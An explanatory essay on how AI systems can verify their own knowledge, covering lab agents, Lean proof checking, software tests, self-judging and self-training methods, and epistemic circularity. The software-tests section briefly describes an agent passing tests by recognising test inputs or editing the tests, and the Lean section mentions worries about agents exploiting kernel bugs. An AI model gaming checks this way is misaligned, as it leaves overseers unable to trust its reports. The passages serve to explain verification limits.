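The experiments tested GPT-5's mixtures much better than its explanations. In the last round, mixtures with the chemical spermidine typically produced about twice as much protein as those without it. GPT-5 suggested that spermidine stabilises the machinery that makes proteins, but the two groups of mixtures could also have differed in other ways. Smith and colleagues call such explanations plausible but in need of further experiments. The mixtures also may not suit other proteins. When the team tried one mixture on twelve other proteins, only six appeared in amounts large enough to see with a standard test. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) therefore limits its claims to this protein and this system.

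A measurement can mislead if the experiment lacks the right control. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a Google agent that designs molecules and tests them with a robot. In one screen, the agent identified a molecule as an improvement, but added controls showed that it did not recognise its target. The agent changed its design rules, and the next round went better. This comes close to the full cycle Sutton asked for, from a false belief through a failed test to a correction. Google still has researchers review the designs and supervise the robot.

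*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) describes an agent that ranked chemicals for making a dye and flagged failed experiments itself. A conventional program produced the same ranking, and chemists confirmed that the agent had read the measurements correctly. This agreement is evidence that the agent can judge such results, although people were still checking its work.

A laboratory can test only what its equipment allows. In *Self-Building Labs*, by Bai, Zhao and colleagues, AI agents develop the abilities a lab is missing, first in simulation and then on real robots. For one experiment on light-emitting particles, the agents built up a 19-stage robotic procedure. Researchers set the goals and approved the plans.

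The time and money needed for testing may limit this approach more than skill does. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that a program can check a candidate proof almost for free, while a biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. GPT-5 had an unusually favourable problem, which involved a glowing protein and could be answered within a day. Testing whether a drug prevents dementia might take years, and the result could still be unclear.

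### What experience cannot reach

Many facts concern things that nobody can now observe, but some of these can be checked against physical traces. If moa had no wings, their skeletons will have no socket for a wing bone, and a robot in a museum could test that. Other facts survive only in writing. A system can predict that parliamentary records will name Keir Starmer as prime minister in June 2026, but it can test this only by reading a document, which may be wrong or miscopied. No prediction could settle facts that left no evidence, such as whether the number of moa alive on a particular morning 1,000 years ago was odd or even.

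Alfred Lin, one of the interviewers at Sequoia Capital, raised the related objection that school gave him 10,000 years of human knowledge far faster than experience could have, and that engineers have to think through a rocket flight before anyone has made one. Javed replied that an agent's experience would include contact with human culture, and Sutton agreed that agents need to imagine and plan. These replies explain how an agent could acquire such knowledge but not how it would check it, because reading that Caesar crossed the Rubicon tests only a prediction about what the book says.

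Abstract claims are also hard to translate into predictions about what a system could observe. "There is no largest prime number" does not predict anything a camera could record, though a system can check it by proof, which the next section covers. "This tax is unfair" has neither a proof nor an agreed measurement. Replacing it with a prediction about how people will answer a survey would change the subject from fairness to opinion.

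People also choose the reward. Silver and Sutton reply that this takes them very little effort. A user might ask to get fitter, and a neural network would turn this into a score based on heart rate, sleep and steps. The user would occasionally report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the score. Silver and Sutton prefer signals that follow from an action to an expert's opinion given in advance. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can judge it better than an expert who has only read the recipe. The proposal is a sketch, and a user may be satisfied with a plan that is harming them. The reward matters less for checking facts, because whether the robot reaches the wall in 40 steps doesn't depend on the reward. The reward mainly affects which predictions the agent makes and tests.

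Agents built on language models can already do some of what Sutton asks. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that these agents run code and observe what happens. An agent that expects a command to work and gets an error message has tested a prediction against something outside itself. Sutton still objects that the weights never change while the model is in use. His interviewers offered a counterexample, the programming tool Cursor, whose makers update a model from its users' behaviour. Javed accepted this as continual learning but called it inefficient, because it pools data from many people and cannot teach one person's copy something specific. An agent can therefore repeat a mistake it found the day before, unless someone has arranged for it to keep notes.

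## Proof checkers and software tests

Self-verification works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check every step of a long proof in minutes or run a small program thousands of times in a second. A language model can therefore make an attempt, get the result and try again without a person or laboratory. By contrast, GPT-5's laboratory needed about a day to test a batch of mixtures, and the results still didn't show why the best ones worked.

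### How Lean checks a proof

In a formal proof, every step follows a fixed rule of logic, so a computer can check it. Mathematicians mostly use a program called Lean for this, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Lean's library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems that a new proof can build on.

This short Lean proof shows that the sum of two even numbers is even:

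```
theorem even_sum (a b m n : Nat)
    (ha : a = 2 * m) (hb : b = 2 * n) :
    a + b = 2 * (m + n) := by
  calc
    a + b = 2 * m + 2 * n := by rw [ha, hb]
    _     = 2 * (m + n)   := by rw [Nat.mul_add]
```

The first three lines are the statement that if a is twice m and b is twice n, then a + b is twice m + n. The last two lines are the steps of the proof, each with its reason. The first step replaces a and b using the two assumptions. The second uses Nat.mul_add, a theorem from Lean's library, to show that 2 × (m + n) equals 2 × m + 2 × n.

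Suppose the author forgets a 2 and writes "2 * m + n" at the end of the first step. After replacing a and b as instructed, Lean would have to show that 2 × m + 2 × n equals 2 × m + n, so it reports an error. It rejects the theorem, even though the theorem is true, because the proof is wrong.

Most of Lean's software helps people write proofs by turning what they write into a complete proof with every small step filled in. A small program called the kernel then checks those steps, and only the kernel has to be reliable. The kernel applies the same check whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof, and regardless of how confident the author was. A model that fails 99 times out of 100 can still be used to find a correct proof, because the kernel will identify the one attempt that works.

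AI has made formal proofs much faster to write. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and has 500,000 lines. In 2026, Claude wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes the model as working largely autonomously.

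### When the checker is wrong

A kernel is a program and can have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted the "disproof". According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), the kernel failed to check part of an unusual kind of definition, which let it accept a contradiction. Any statement can be proved from a contradiction, so the "disproof" showed nothing about the conjecture. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

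People who want more assurance run a proof through several kernels. The false disproof also passed a slightly outdated version of nanoda, a kernel that another programmer had written separately, but only because nanoda had an unrelated bug. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because its code for such definitions is adapted from the official code, so agreement between those two kernels added no evidence on this point.

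Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, therefore supervised Claude in writing a kernel called con-leche and a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that this proof assumes that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is consistent. The proof does not cover the compiler, the software that turns con-leche into a program a computer can run. To guard against compiler bugs, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same procedure.

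Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a kernel bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner wrote in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had not seen an agent try this unless someone had asked it to.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It states that every zero of the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs, has a real part of ½, apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Knowing where the zeros are helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur.

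On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. He published 17 million lines of Lean instead of a traditional paper in English, as Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

In a note quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes how he and Claude divided the work. He planned to combine two ideas that had appeared together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the right full-scale version of that setting. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He credits Claude with proposing a chain of √X constructions called theta lifts for a sum of length X. He expected this choice of length to astonish other mathematicians.

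Outside mathematicians began checking the proof the same day. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors. He also listed the proof's axioms, the assumptions it uses without proving them. An author could cheat by adding the Riemann hypothesis itself as an axiom, but Alpöge's proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. Two proof checkers, Nanoda and con-leche, accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes and just over three minutes, respectively.

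Sutherland had Claude Code run these checks, so the same family of models helped to write the proof, one of the kernels and the commands that ran the checks. But anyone with a large enough computer could repeat them, and many people did. Michael Rubinstein, at the University of Waterloo, started from the archive Alpöge had published and got the same results.

On 21 November the people who maintain Lean and its library certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people had compiled the code by then. The kernels worked on an exported copy, so malicious code hidden among the 17 million lines could not have interfered with them. Four days later a team at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a version with about 76,000 lines. It passed all six kernels that Rubinstein (2026) lists in *Alpöge/Claude proof of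 the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

Nobody has read the original proof from beginning to end. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein has been using three AI systems to help write a guide for human readers. The second draft has 265 pages and still relies on 13 statements it does not fully prove.

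Sutton argued that if people have to check a system's knowledge, the system can't grow beyond what they can monitor and understand. This proof is far beyond that limit, yet mathematicians could be sure of it within a day because they only had to understand the statement of the theorem.

### Whether the statement is the right one

A proof that Lean accepts shows that a formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. It does not show that the statement means what its author intended, or that the axioms are free of contradiction. Gödel's theorem makes it hard to settle whether the axioms are consistent from within the system, as a later section explains.

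The second problem is common in practice. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, gives this attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem:

For all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice this mistake, since nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made the statement too easy would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept a proof of it and the author might believe that the real theorem had been proved.

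Misleading definitions cause the same problem. For *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny wrote seven tiny files that all compile, five of which seem to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Automatic checks can catch some of the files, which rely on an extra axiom or skip the kernel. But three of the seven have misleading definitions or types, which every kernel accepted and only someone who read the definitions would notice.

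For the Riemann hypothesis, people had settled this question in advance. The statement was already in Mathlib, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that put it there. It takes up two lines:

For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is ½.

Experts in Lean and in number theory had examined this statement and the definition of ζ behind it. After Alpöge released his proof, volunteers put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib. Two programs then compared it with the theorem he had proved and found an exact match. Because other people had written the statement before the proof existed, neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to make the proof easier.

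Many statements need much more reading, because the work of checking grows with the length of the definitions, though not with the length of the proofs. Mathlib does not yet have all the definitions for the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, so one attempt to state it relies on over 10,000 extra lines. An AI system at the company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose definitions take up about 5,600 lines. According to Xena, nobody is known to have carefully checked the hardest of those definitions.

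Sometimes the Lean code does not cover a paper's main claim at all. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. Xena counts around 38 for which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more than that, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume it covered the main result.

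A formal proof may also differ from the English one it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. When a model translates an argument into Lean, it can replace a faulty step with one that works. Lean then checks only the new argument, so a successful check doesn't show that the English proof is correct. The theorem is still proved if its formal statement is right.

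### What software tests can miss

Programmers usually check a program by running tests. A test gives the program an input and compares the output with the right answer. Suppose a program treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. It passes tests for 2000, 2023 and 2024, but it is wrong about 2100, which will not be a leap year.

A failed test shows that the program or the test is wrong, while a passed test covers only the input tested. If a program gives wrong answers for one input in a thousand, it still has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests chosen at random (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Testing every input is rarely possible, since even a program that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

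Tests can also miss an error when the same model writes both the tests and the program. If a model has wrongly learned that every fourth year is a leap year, it may write a program that treats 2100 as a leap year and a test that expects this result, so the program will pass. This is the same problem as with copied sources, since both errors have the same origin.

An agent can also deliberately pass tests without doing the task. It might write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, or it might change the tests. Anyone who relies on the test results therefore needs to know whether the agent cheats. Once people have checked the statement a Lean proof proves, however, the proof deserves the same trust whoever wrote it.

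A proof about a program can cover every possible input, as the one for con-leche does. But someone has to state exactly what the program should do, and a proof that a program meets the wrong description is no more useful than a test that expects the wrong answer. The description for con-leche is short: the program must never accept a contradiction. A description for a program that recommends films would be much harder to write.

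### Judging solutions without a proof checker

Most mathematical writing is in ordinary language, which Lean cannot check. Developers have therefore trained language models to judge it.

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of training three small models on the same set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. In one, the model solved problems and got a reward for each right answer. In the other, it only judged whether its own solutions were right, and got a reward for each correct judgment. In both cases, a program determined whether a solution was right by comparing its final answer with an answer key. Each batch used to train judging contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a model could not succeed by judging every solution right.

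The researchers then had the models judge solutions written by a different model. The table shows the share of verdicts that were correct.

| Weights | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does not make a model better at judging solutions. Their results for the two smaller models support this, but the largest model's judging improved nearly as much from learning to solve problems as from learning to judge solutions.

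Learning to judge also made the models better at solving, which was the more surprising result. On six mathematics tests, models trained only as judges got 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4% right on average, from smallest to largest, while those trained to solve got 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9%. The judges also wrote much shorter solutions. The largest used about a quarter as many tokens, perhaps because it did less rechecking that made no difference to the answer. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the best average for the smallest and largest models, at 22.7% and 40.3%.

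Even the best of these judges was wrong about three times in ten. During training, the program checked only final answers, so a solution that reached the right number by faulty reasoning counted as right. As a result, the training did little to teach the models to spot such faults.

This approach does not work for proofs, because the question already contains the answer and only the reasoning matters. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to read a proof, list its faults and give it a score of 0, ½ or 1. The model first learned from proofs that mathematicians had scored by hand. A model trained only on scores could give the right score while inventing faults, so a second check examined whether the listed faults were real.

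The researchers then used the judge's scores as the reward for training a model to write proofs. That model also had to assess its own work, and it received a higher reward for reporting a fault than for claiming that a bad proof was complete. As its proofs became harder to judge, the researchers ran the judge many times on each one and used the combined verdicts as new training examples. By the last two rounds of training, these verdicts had entirely replaced the mathematicians' scores. Using a large amount of computation on each problem, the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a difficult competition for university students.

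These strong results show that a model can learn to find real faults in its own reasoning. But the judge is still a language model that learned its standards from people's scores, so it may miss gaps that Lean would always catch. If it consistently misses a certain kind of gap, running it 64 times will not reveal the gap, and the proof-writer will learn that such gaps are acceptable.

### Birds in a formal system

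Lean can also check proofs about birds. If someone enters "every bird has wings" and "a canary is a bird" as assumptions, Lean will accept a one-line proof that a canary has wings. If they change the first assumption to "every bird has wheels", Lean will accept a proof that a canary has wheels, because it doesn't check whether assumptions are true. So even a perfect proof checker doesn't remove the weakness that Sutton saw in the databases of 2001.

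Defining a bird as an animal with feathers and wings removes the assumption. "Birds have wings" then follows from the definition, and no discovery could refute it. But someone now has to find out whether a moa is a bird under this definition.

In mathematics, the definitions settle what the objects are. A number is even if it fits the definition, and no observation is needed. But people learned that moa had no wings by examining their bones. If a system assumes that every bird has wings and that a moa is a bird, Lean will certify that a moa has wings, and all six kernels will accept the proof.

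## Correcting what is stored after an error is found

Under Sutton's principle, a system that finds an error must also correct it. A program can delete a false entry from a knowledge base, and a truth maintenance system can retract whatever depended on it. A language model has no separate entry to delete, because the weights that store one fact also help store others.

### Editing a fact in the weights

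Researchers have tried to change single facts without retraining the whole network. An early and influential method was ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. It treats one layer of the network as a lookup table. The layer receives a list of numbers, the key k, which represents a subject such as the musician Prince. It multiplies the key by a grid of weights, W, and the result, Wk, carries information about Prince to later layers.

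To edit a fact, a program searches for a result v* that would make the model give the new answer. It then changes the weights so that Prince's key produces v*. The simplest change that does this is

W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The edit also affects other subjects, moving the output for a subject with key j by (v* − Wk) times the ratio kᵀj / kᵀk. If the ratio is 0.6, that subject gets 60% of a change meant only for Prince. If the ratio is zero, the output stays the same, even if the fact should have changed along with the edited one.

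ROME uses a formula that limits how much an edit changes the outputs for typical keys. A later method, AlphaEdit, allows only edits that leave the outputs for a chosen set of keys unchanged.

### One edit and its consequences

*The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) gives the example of assigning Prince a new sibling. If a knowledge base stores his sibling in one place and derives related answers from that entry when someone asks, replacing the entry updates them all. In a neural network, an edit may change the answer to "Who is Prince's sibling?" but leave related answers unchanged.

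*SUIT* (2025) tested three editing methods on 100 edits about well-known subjects. The table shows how often the edited model answered each kind of follow-up question correctly, with the Prince edit as an example.

| Follow-up question | Should the answer change? | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the sibling of Prince Rogers Nelson (his full name)? | Yes | 13% | 100% | 100% |
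| What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Yes | 26% | 48% | 50% |
| Who is the new sibling's sibling? | Yes | 19% | 21% | 26% |
| Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince)? | Yes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Who is Prince's mother? | No | 22% | 60% | 50% |

The values of exactly 0 and 100 may mean that there were few questions of those kinds, but the pattern fits the formula. The edit can easily disturb the answer to a question about Prince's mother, because that question starts from Prince. A question about Paisley Park Records starts from a different subject, so it may never use the key that the edit changed.

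*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems with five editing methods on GPT-J, an old model with 6 billion weights. On average, 63% of the facts that should have changed did, but the edits also broke 65% of the facts that should have stayed the same. The damage tended to be worse when the keys of those facts were close together or close to the edited key.

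Their own method lists the related facts before it changes the weights, plans the changes together, and rejects edits that seem too risky. This improved both results, but it depends on the list being good. All these methods also need a person or another system to supply the correct answer, because finding an error doesn't show what the correct answer is.

### Training a model on answers it approves

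Developers can also try to correct many answers at once. A model writes several answers to each question, judges them, and trains on those it approves. The new version repeats the process.

Only the questions come from outside, so it is not obvious why this should help. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept that the process cannot create information the model lacks, but argue that it can make existing information easier to retrieve. A model writes one token at a time, and the most likely first token does not always begin the most likely complete answer. Finding the best complete answer can take a long search, although scoring any given answer is easy. Training on the highest-scoring answers teaches the model to produce them without the search. Huang and colleagues call this sharpening.

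In one version of the theory, an answer's score is the logarithm of the probability p that the original model gives it. The ideal result of training is a model whose new probabilities are proportional to

p^(1 + 1/β)

Here β controls how far training may move the model from where it started. If β is 1, training squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives "Canberra" 60% and "Sydney" 40% as the capital of Australia, training would change these to 69% and 31%. If the starting probabilities were swapped, training would raise the wrong answer, "Sydney", from 60% to 69%.

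Huang and colleagues tested seven models on six tasks and found that choosing the most probable of 50 answers often beat the model's usual answer. One model assigned noticeably higher probability to its correct solutions to mathematics problems than to its wrong ones. There is much less to search for when the answer is a short fact. If the model already assigns a wrong date the highest probability, sharpening will raise that probability further.

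### Learning from a majority vote

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used majority votes to train models on questions without answer keys. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, has a model answer each question 64 times and treats the most common answer as correct. It then trains the model on 32 of the attempts, rewarding those that match the majority.

Researchers trained several models on the test questions without the answers. The score of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on a difficult 2024 mathematics competition and from 46.7% to 83.4% on a broader set of problems. On graduate-level science questions, which depend more on knowledge, its score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%, while five other models gained between 1 and 5 points.

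The method can work even when the majority is wrong. Suppose the right answer is 7 and ten attempts give 12 three times, 7 once, and six other numbers once each. The program wrongly rewards the three 12s and wrongly denies the 7 a reward, but it correctly denies the other six. In the 2024 competition, the majority answer was right for only 37% of problems at the start, yet 92% of the reward decisions were correct. This depends on the wrong answers differing from one another. If nine of ten attempts give the same wrong answer, nearly all the reward decisions are wrong.

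Taking more votes does not solve this. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 40% of the time, a majority of 11 attempts will be wrong about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, show that a system generally cannot detect such a wrong majority without outside information. In their tests, training on majority-vote answers cut a small model's score on multiple-choice mathematics from 39.5% to 10.9%, about the same as guessing among ten options. A larger model in the same family improved from 72.4% to 76.1%.

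*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a run in which a model learned to answer "1" to almost everything. The average reward rose from 1.35 to 2.00, close to its maximum, because the attempts now agreed with each other. Accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, roughly the share of questions whose answer was 1.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested five rewards based on how much a model's answers agreed or how confident it was. Scores usually rose and then fell, and even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 training steps. When the researchers trained a model on each of 25 problems separately, rewarding confidence, its preferred answer switched between right and wrong on only three. On the other 22, the model became surer of the answer it had preferred at the start.

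Training on sets of up to 128 problems did not cause a collapse. He et al. even trained a model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, the majority answer was wrong on all 32, yet the model had improved on two other mathematics tests. Training can therefore improve a model's general reasoning while making it more certain of particular errors. A developer who looked only at the other tests would miss those errors.

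Some remedies set stricter conditions for the reward. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding the leading answer only when it is well ahead of the others. This removes many unreliable rewards on hard questions, but a wrong answer that the model gives nearly every time would still be rewarded. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead proposes giving more weight to answers that pass a check with an outside tool. For example, a calculation can expose a wrong sum no matter how many attempts agree on it.

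### Self-Verified Distillation

Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, had models check each answer instead of counting votes. A model wrote eight solutions to each question and checked each one in three ways. First, it guessed the question from the solution alone and compared its guess with the real question. Second, it looked for factual or logical errors. Third, it judged whether the solution was complete and correct. The model ran each check five times and kept a solution only if it passed every time. It then trained on one accepted solution per question.

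The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, with and without the checks.

| Test | Before training | Trained on unchecked answers | Trained on approved answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 59.3% | 62.3% | 69.3% |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 39.3% | 41.0% | 46.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 50.8% | 56.1% | 60.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (mixed subjects) | 8.5% | 9.7% | 10.0% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 45.1% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
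| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 37.5% | 36.4% | 41.9% |

The checks clearly helped, especially in programming, where training on unchecked answers made the model worse. In mathematics, the average gain was 8.4 points (the abstract's figure of 16.7 adds the gains on two tests). With a single question about whether the solution was correct, also asked five times, the average gain was only 4.9 points. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, improved on five of the six tests but fell from 12.3% to 11.4% on Humanity's Last Exam.

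The method needs no answer key for its training questions, but people wrote the checking instructions. Lee and Liang also used other tests with known answers to decide which version of each trained model to keep. Most of the questions required reasoning, so the results provide little evidence about whether the method can correct a wrongly learned date. In the factual check, the model is instructed to lean towards accepting a statement when unsure. Lee and Liang warn that the training could reinforce systematic mistakes.

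### How a lenient checker entrenches an error

For example, suppose a model answers 100 factual questions, each with one tempting wrong answer. On 80 of them, it gives the right answer 70% of the time. On the other 20, it gives the wrong answer 70% of the time. In one of those 20, it usually says that moa lived in Australia instead of New Zealand.

The model also checks its answers, approving its usual answer 90% of the time and the alternative 60% of the time, regardless of which is right. At the start, it approves 71% of all wrong answers, close to the 68% that Gemma approved in the study by Kumaran and colleagues. Each round, the model trains until it gives each answer as often as that answer appeared among the approved ones.

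For the moa question, the first round starts with 70 wrong answers and 30 right ones in every 100. The checker approves 63 and 18 of them, so 78% of the approved answers are wrong. If the approval rates stay the same, later rounds go as follows:

| Round | Wrong answers to the moa question | Right answers to all 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 62% |
| 1 | 78% | 67% |
| 3 | 89% | 73% |
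| 5 | 95% | 77% |

Overall accuracy rises because the model answers more consistently on the 80 questions it usually gets right. But the 20 consistent errors become harder to detect by repeating the question, because those answers also vary less. At the start, the chance that ten answers to the moa question would all be "Australia" would be only 3%. After five rounds, it would be 58%.

If an outside checker passes 90% of right answers to the moa question and 30% of wrong ones, the share of wrong answers falls from 70% to 44% after one round and to 8% after three. A checker that makes mistakes can still correct the model, as long as it passes the right answer to that question more often than the wrong one.

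### Repeated training on model output

Training on a model's output without checking it can cause a different kind of decline, called model collapse. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that repeatedly training models on unfiltered output from earlier models made later models' output less varied and less like the original data.

Rare information can disappear by chance when a model is trained on another model's output. Suppose 0.2% of a model's sentences about birds mention that moa had no wings. A sample of 1,000 sentences has about a 14% chance of omitting this fact (0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.135). A new model trained only on a sample that omits it could not learn the fact, and neither could later models trained only on that model's output.

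Later work shows that a checker can prevent the decline. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, studied a simple program that learns to sort examples into two classes from labels written by an AI model. If the checker passes correct labels at rate φ and wrong ones at rate ψ, training succeeds as long as the share of wrong labels is below

p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

The limit is 50% with no checker and would be 59% with Gemma's approval rates of 98% and 68%. At the limit, half the labels that pass are wrong. The result assumes unlimited data and the same pass rates throughout, so it does not cover a checker that approves some kinds of error more often than others.

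Feng and colleagues also found that a stronger model is not always a better checker. Llama 2 chose more useful training examples from its own news summaries than the newer Llama 3 did.

A biased checker has a lasting effect on a model that is retrained on the output it approves. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small image model on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own output. The digits became clearer when an outside checker filtered that output, but degraded badly without one. Their mathematical analysis of a simpler model shows that filtering reduces random error at first, but repeated retraining gradually moves the model towards whatever the checker treats as correct. If the checker is wrong, the early gains stall and may reverse. A model repeatedly retrained on answers checked against an encyclopedia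 with the wrong date for the moa's extinction would therefore tend to learn that date.

Documents can still help if they are better than the model's memory. Huang, Zhong and colleagues, in *Empowering Self-Learning of LLMs*, had a model write questions from Wikipedia passages, state the facts needed to answer them, and compare those facts with the passages. The model then trained only on the material that scored well. Its average score on six tests rose from 52.8% to 56.5%. GPT-4 scored the material in the first round, which accounted for 1.6 points of the gain, and the model scored its own material in the other three rounds.

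### How deployed systems get corrected

Wang and colleagues note that developers still normally freeze a model's weights before releasing it. To correct the weights, developers train a new version. Cursor's regularly updated model is a partial exception. People decide when to retrain, which data to add and whether the new version is good enough to release. Models can write and filter much of the training material, but the methods described here still relied on people for questions, source texts or tests with known answers.

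Between releases, a system can keep corrections in an external memory, a store of notes that a program adds to the model's input when they seem relevant. As in a knowledge base, a person or program can read a note, record its source, and delete it if it proves false. An agent can write notes itself, but a false note will mislead the agent each time the program retrieves it. Someone also has to decide which sources may change a note and which take priority when notes conflict.

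Search gives a model current documents without storing a correction. It works only if the system decides to search and then follows what it finds. Grokipedia's outdated pages show that a system may not search.

Notes and search don't change a model's weights. Suppose a model learned that Keir Starmer is prime minister, and a stored note records that Andy Burnham has replaced him. The model can answer correctly while the note is in its input, but it may name Starmer again if the program fails to retrieve the note next time.

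## Whether any system can vouch for its own reliability

Every method of checking relies on something that could be wrong. A robot that tests whether an object is a chair by sitting on it relies on the routine that detects whether it is sitting. An engineer could write a second routine to test the first, but the second might also be faulty. The series of checkers must go on forever, stop at one that nothing has checked, or return to one that the system has already used.

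The easiest way for a language model to check an answer is to consult its own weights again, because they are always available. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein discussed this kind of checking with the example of someone who tries to confirm a remembered train time by picturing the page of the timetable. He compared it to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. If the picture also comes from memory, it may contain the same mistake as the remembered time.

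When a language model makes the same error every time, asking it again only buys another copy of the paper.

### Looking again at the goldfinch

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* traces the difficulty to the ancient sceptics and states it as two claims about any source of beliefs:

- We can know that a belief from the source is true only if we first know that the source is reliable.
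- We can know that the source is reliable only if we first know that some beliefs from it are true.

Together, the two claims make knowledge impossible. A different source could confirm the beliefs, but both apply to that source too, and eventually we run out of sources.

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, showed how hard it is to check the reliability of the senses without relying on them. If you say there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, I can check by looking, but then I rely on my own eyes. I could set up a camera, but someone has to look at the photographs. If another instrument reads the photographs, someone has to read that instrument.

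Successful predictions can't independently show that our senses are reliable, because we use those senses to find out whether a prediction came true. Sutton's proposal that a system should test its knowledge against experience has the same problem. A robot can check its estimate of the distance to a wall by driving there, but it relies on a sensor to detect that it has arrived.

Suppose someone checks a large sample of beliefs based on sight, hearing and touch, finds that 97% are true, and concludes that the senses are reliable. That conclusion is not one of the argument's premises, but the person had to trust the senses to establish those premises. Alston called this epistemic circularity.

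He did not think this makes the argument worthless. If seeing a goldfinch gives someone good reason to believe it is there, even without prior proof that eyesight is reliable, then the argument's premises are justified and can support its conclusion. But the argument cannot persuade anyone who really doubts the senses, since that person will also doubt the premises.

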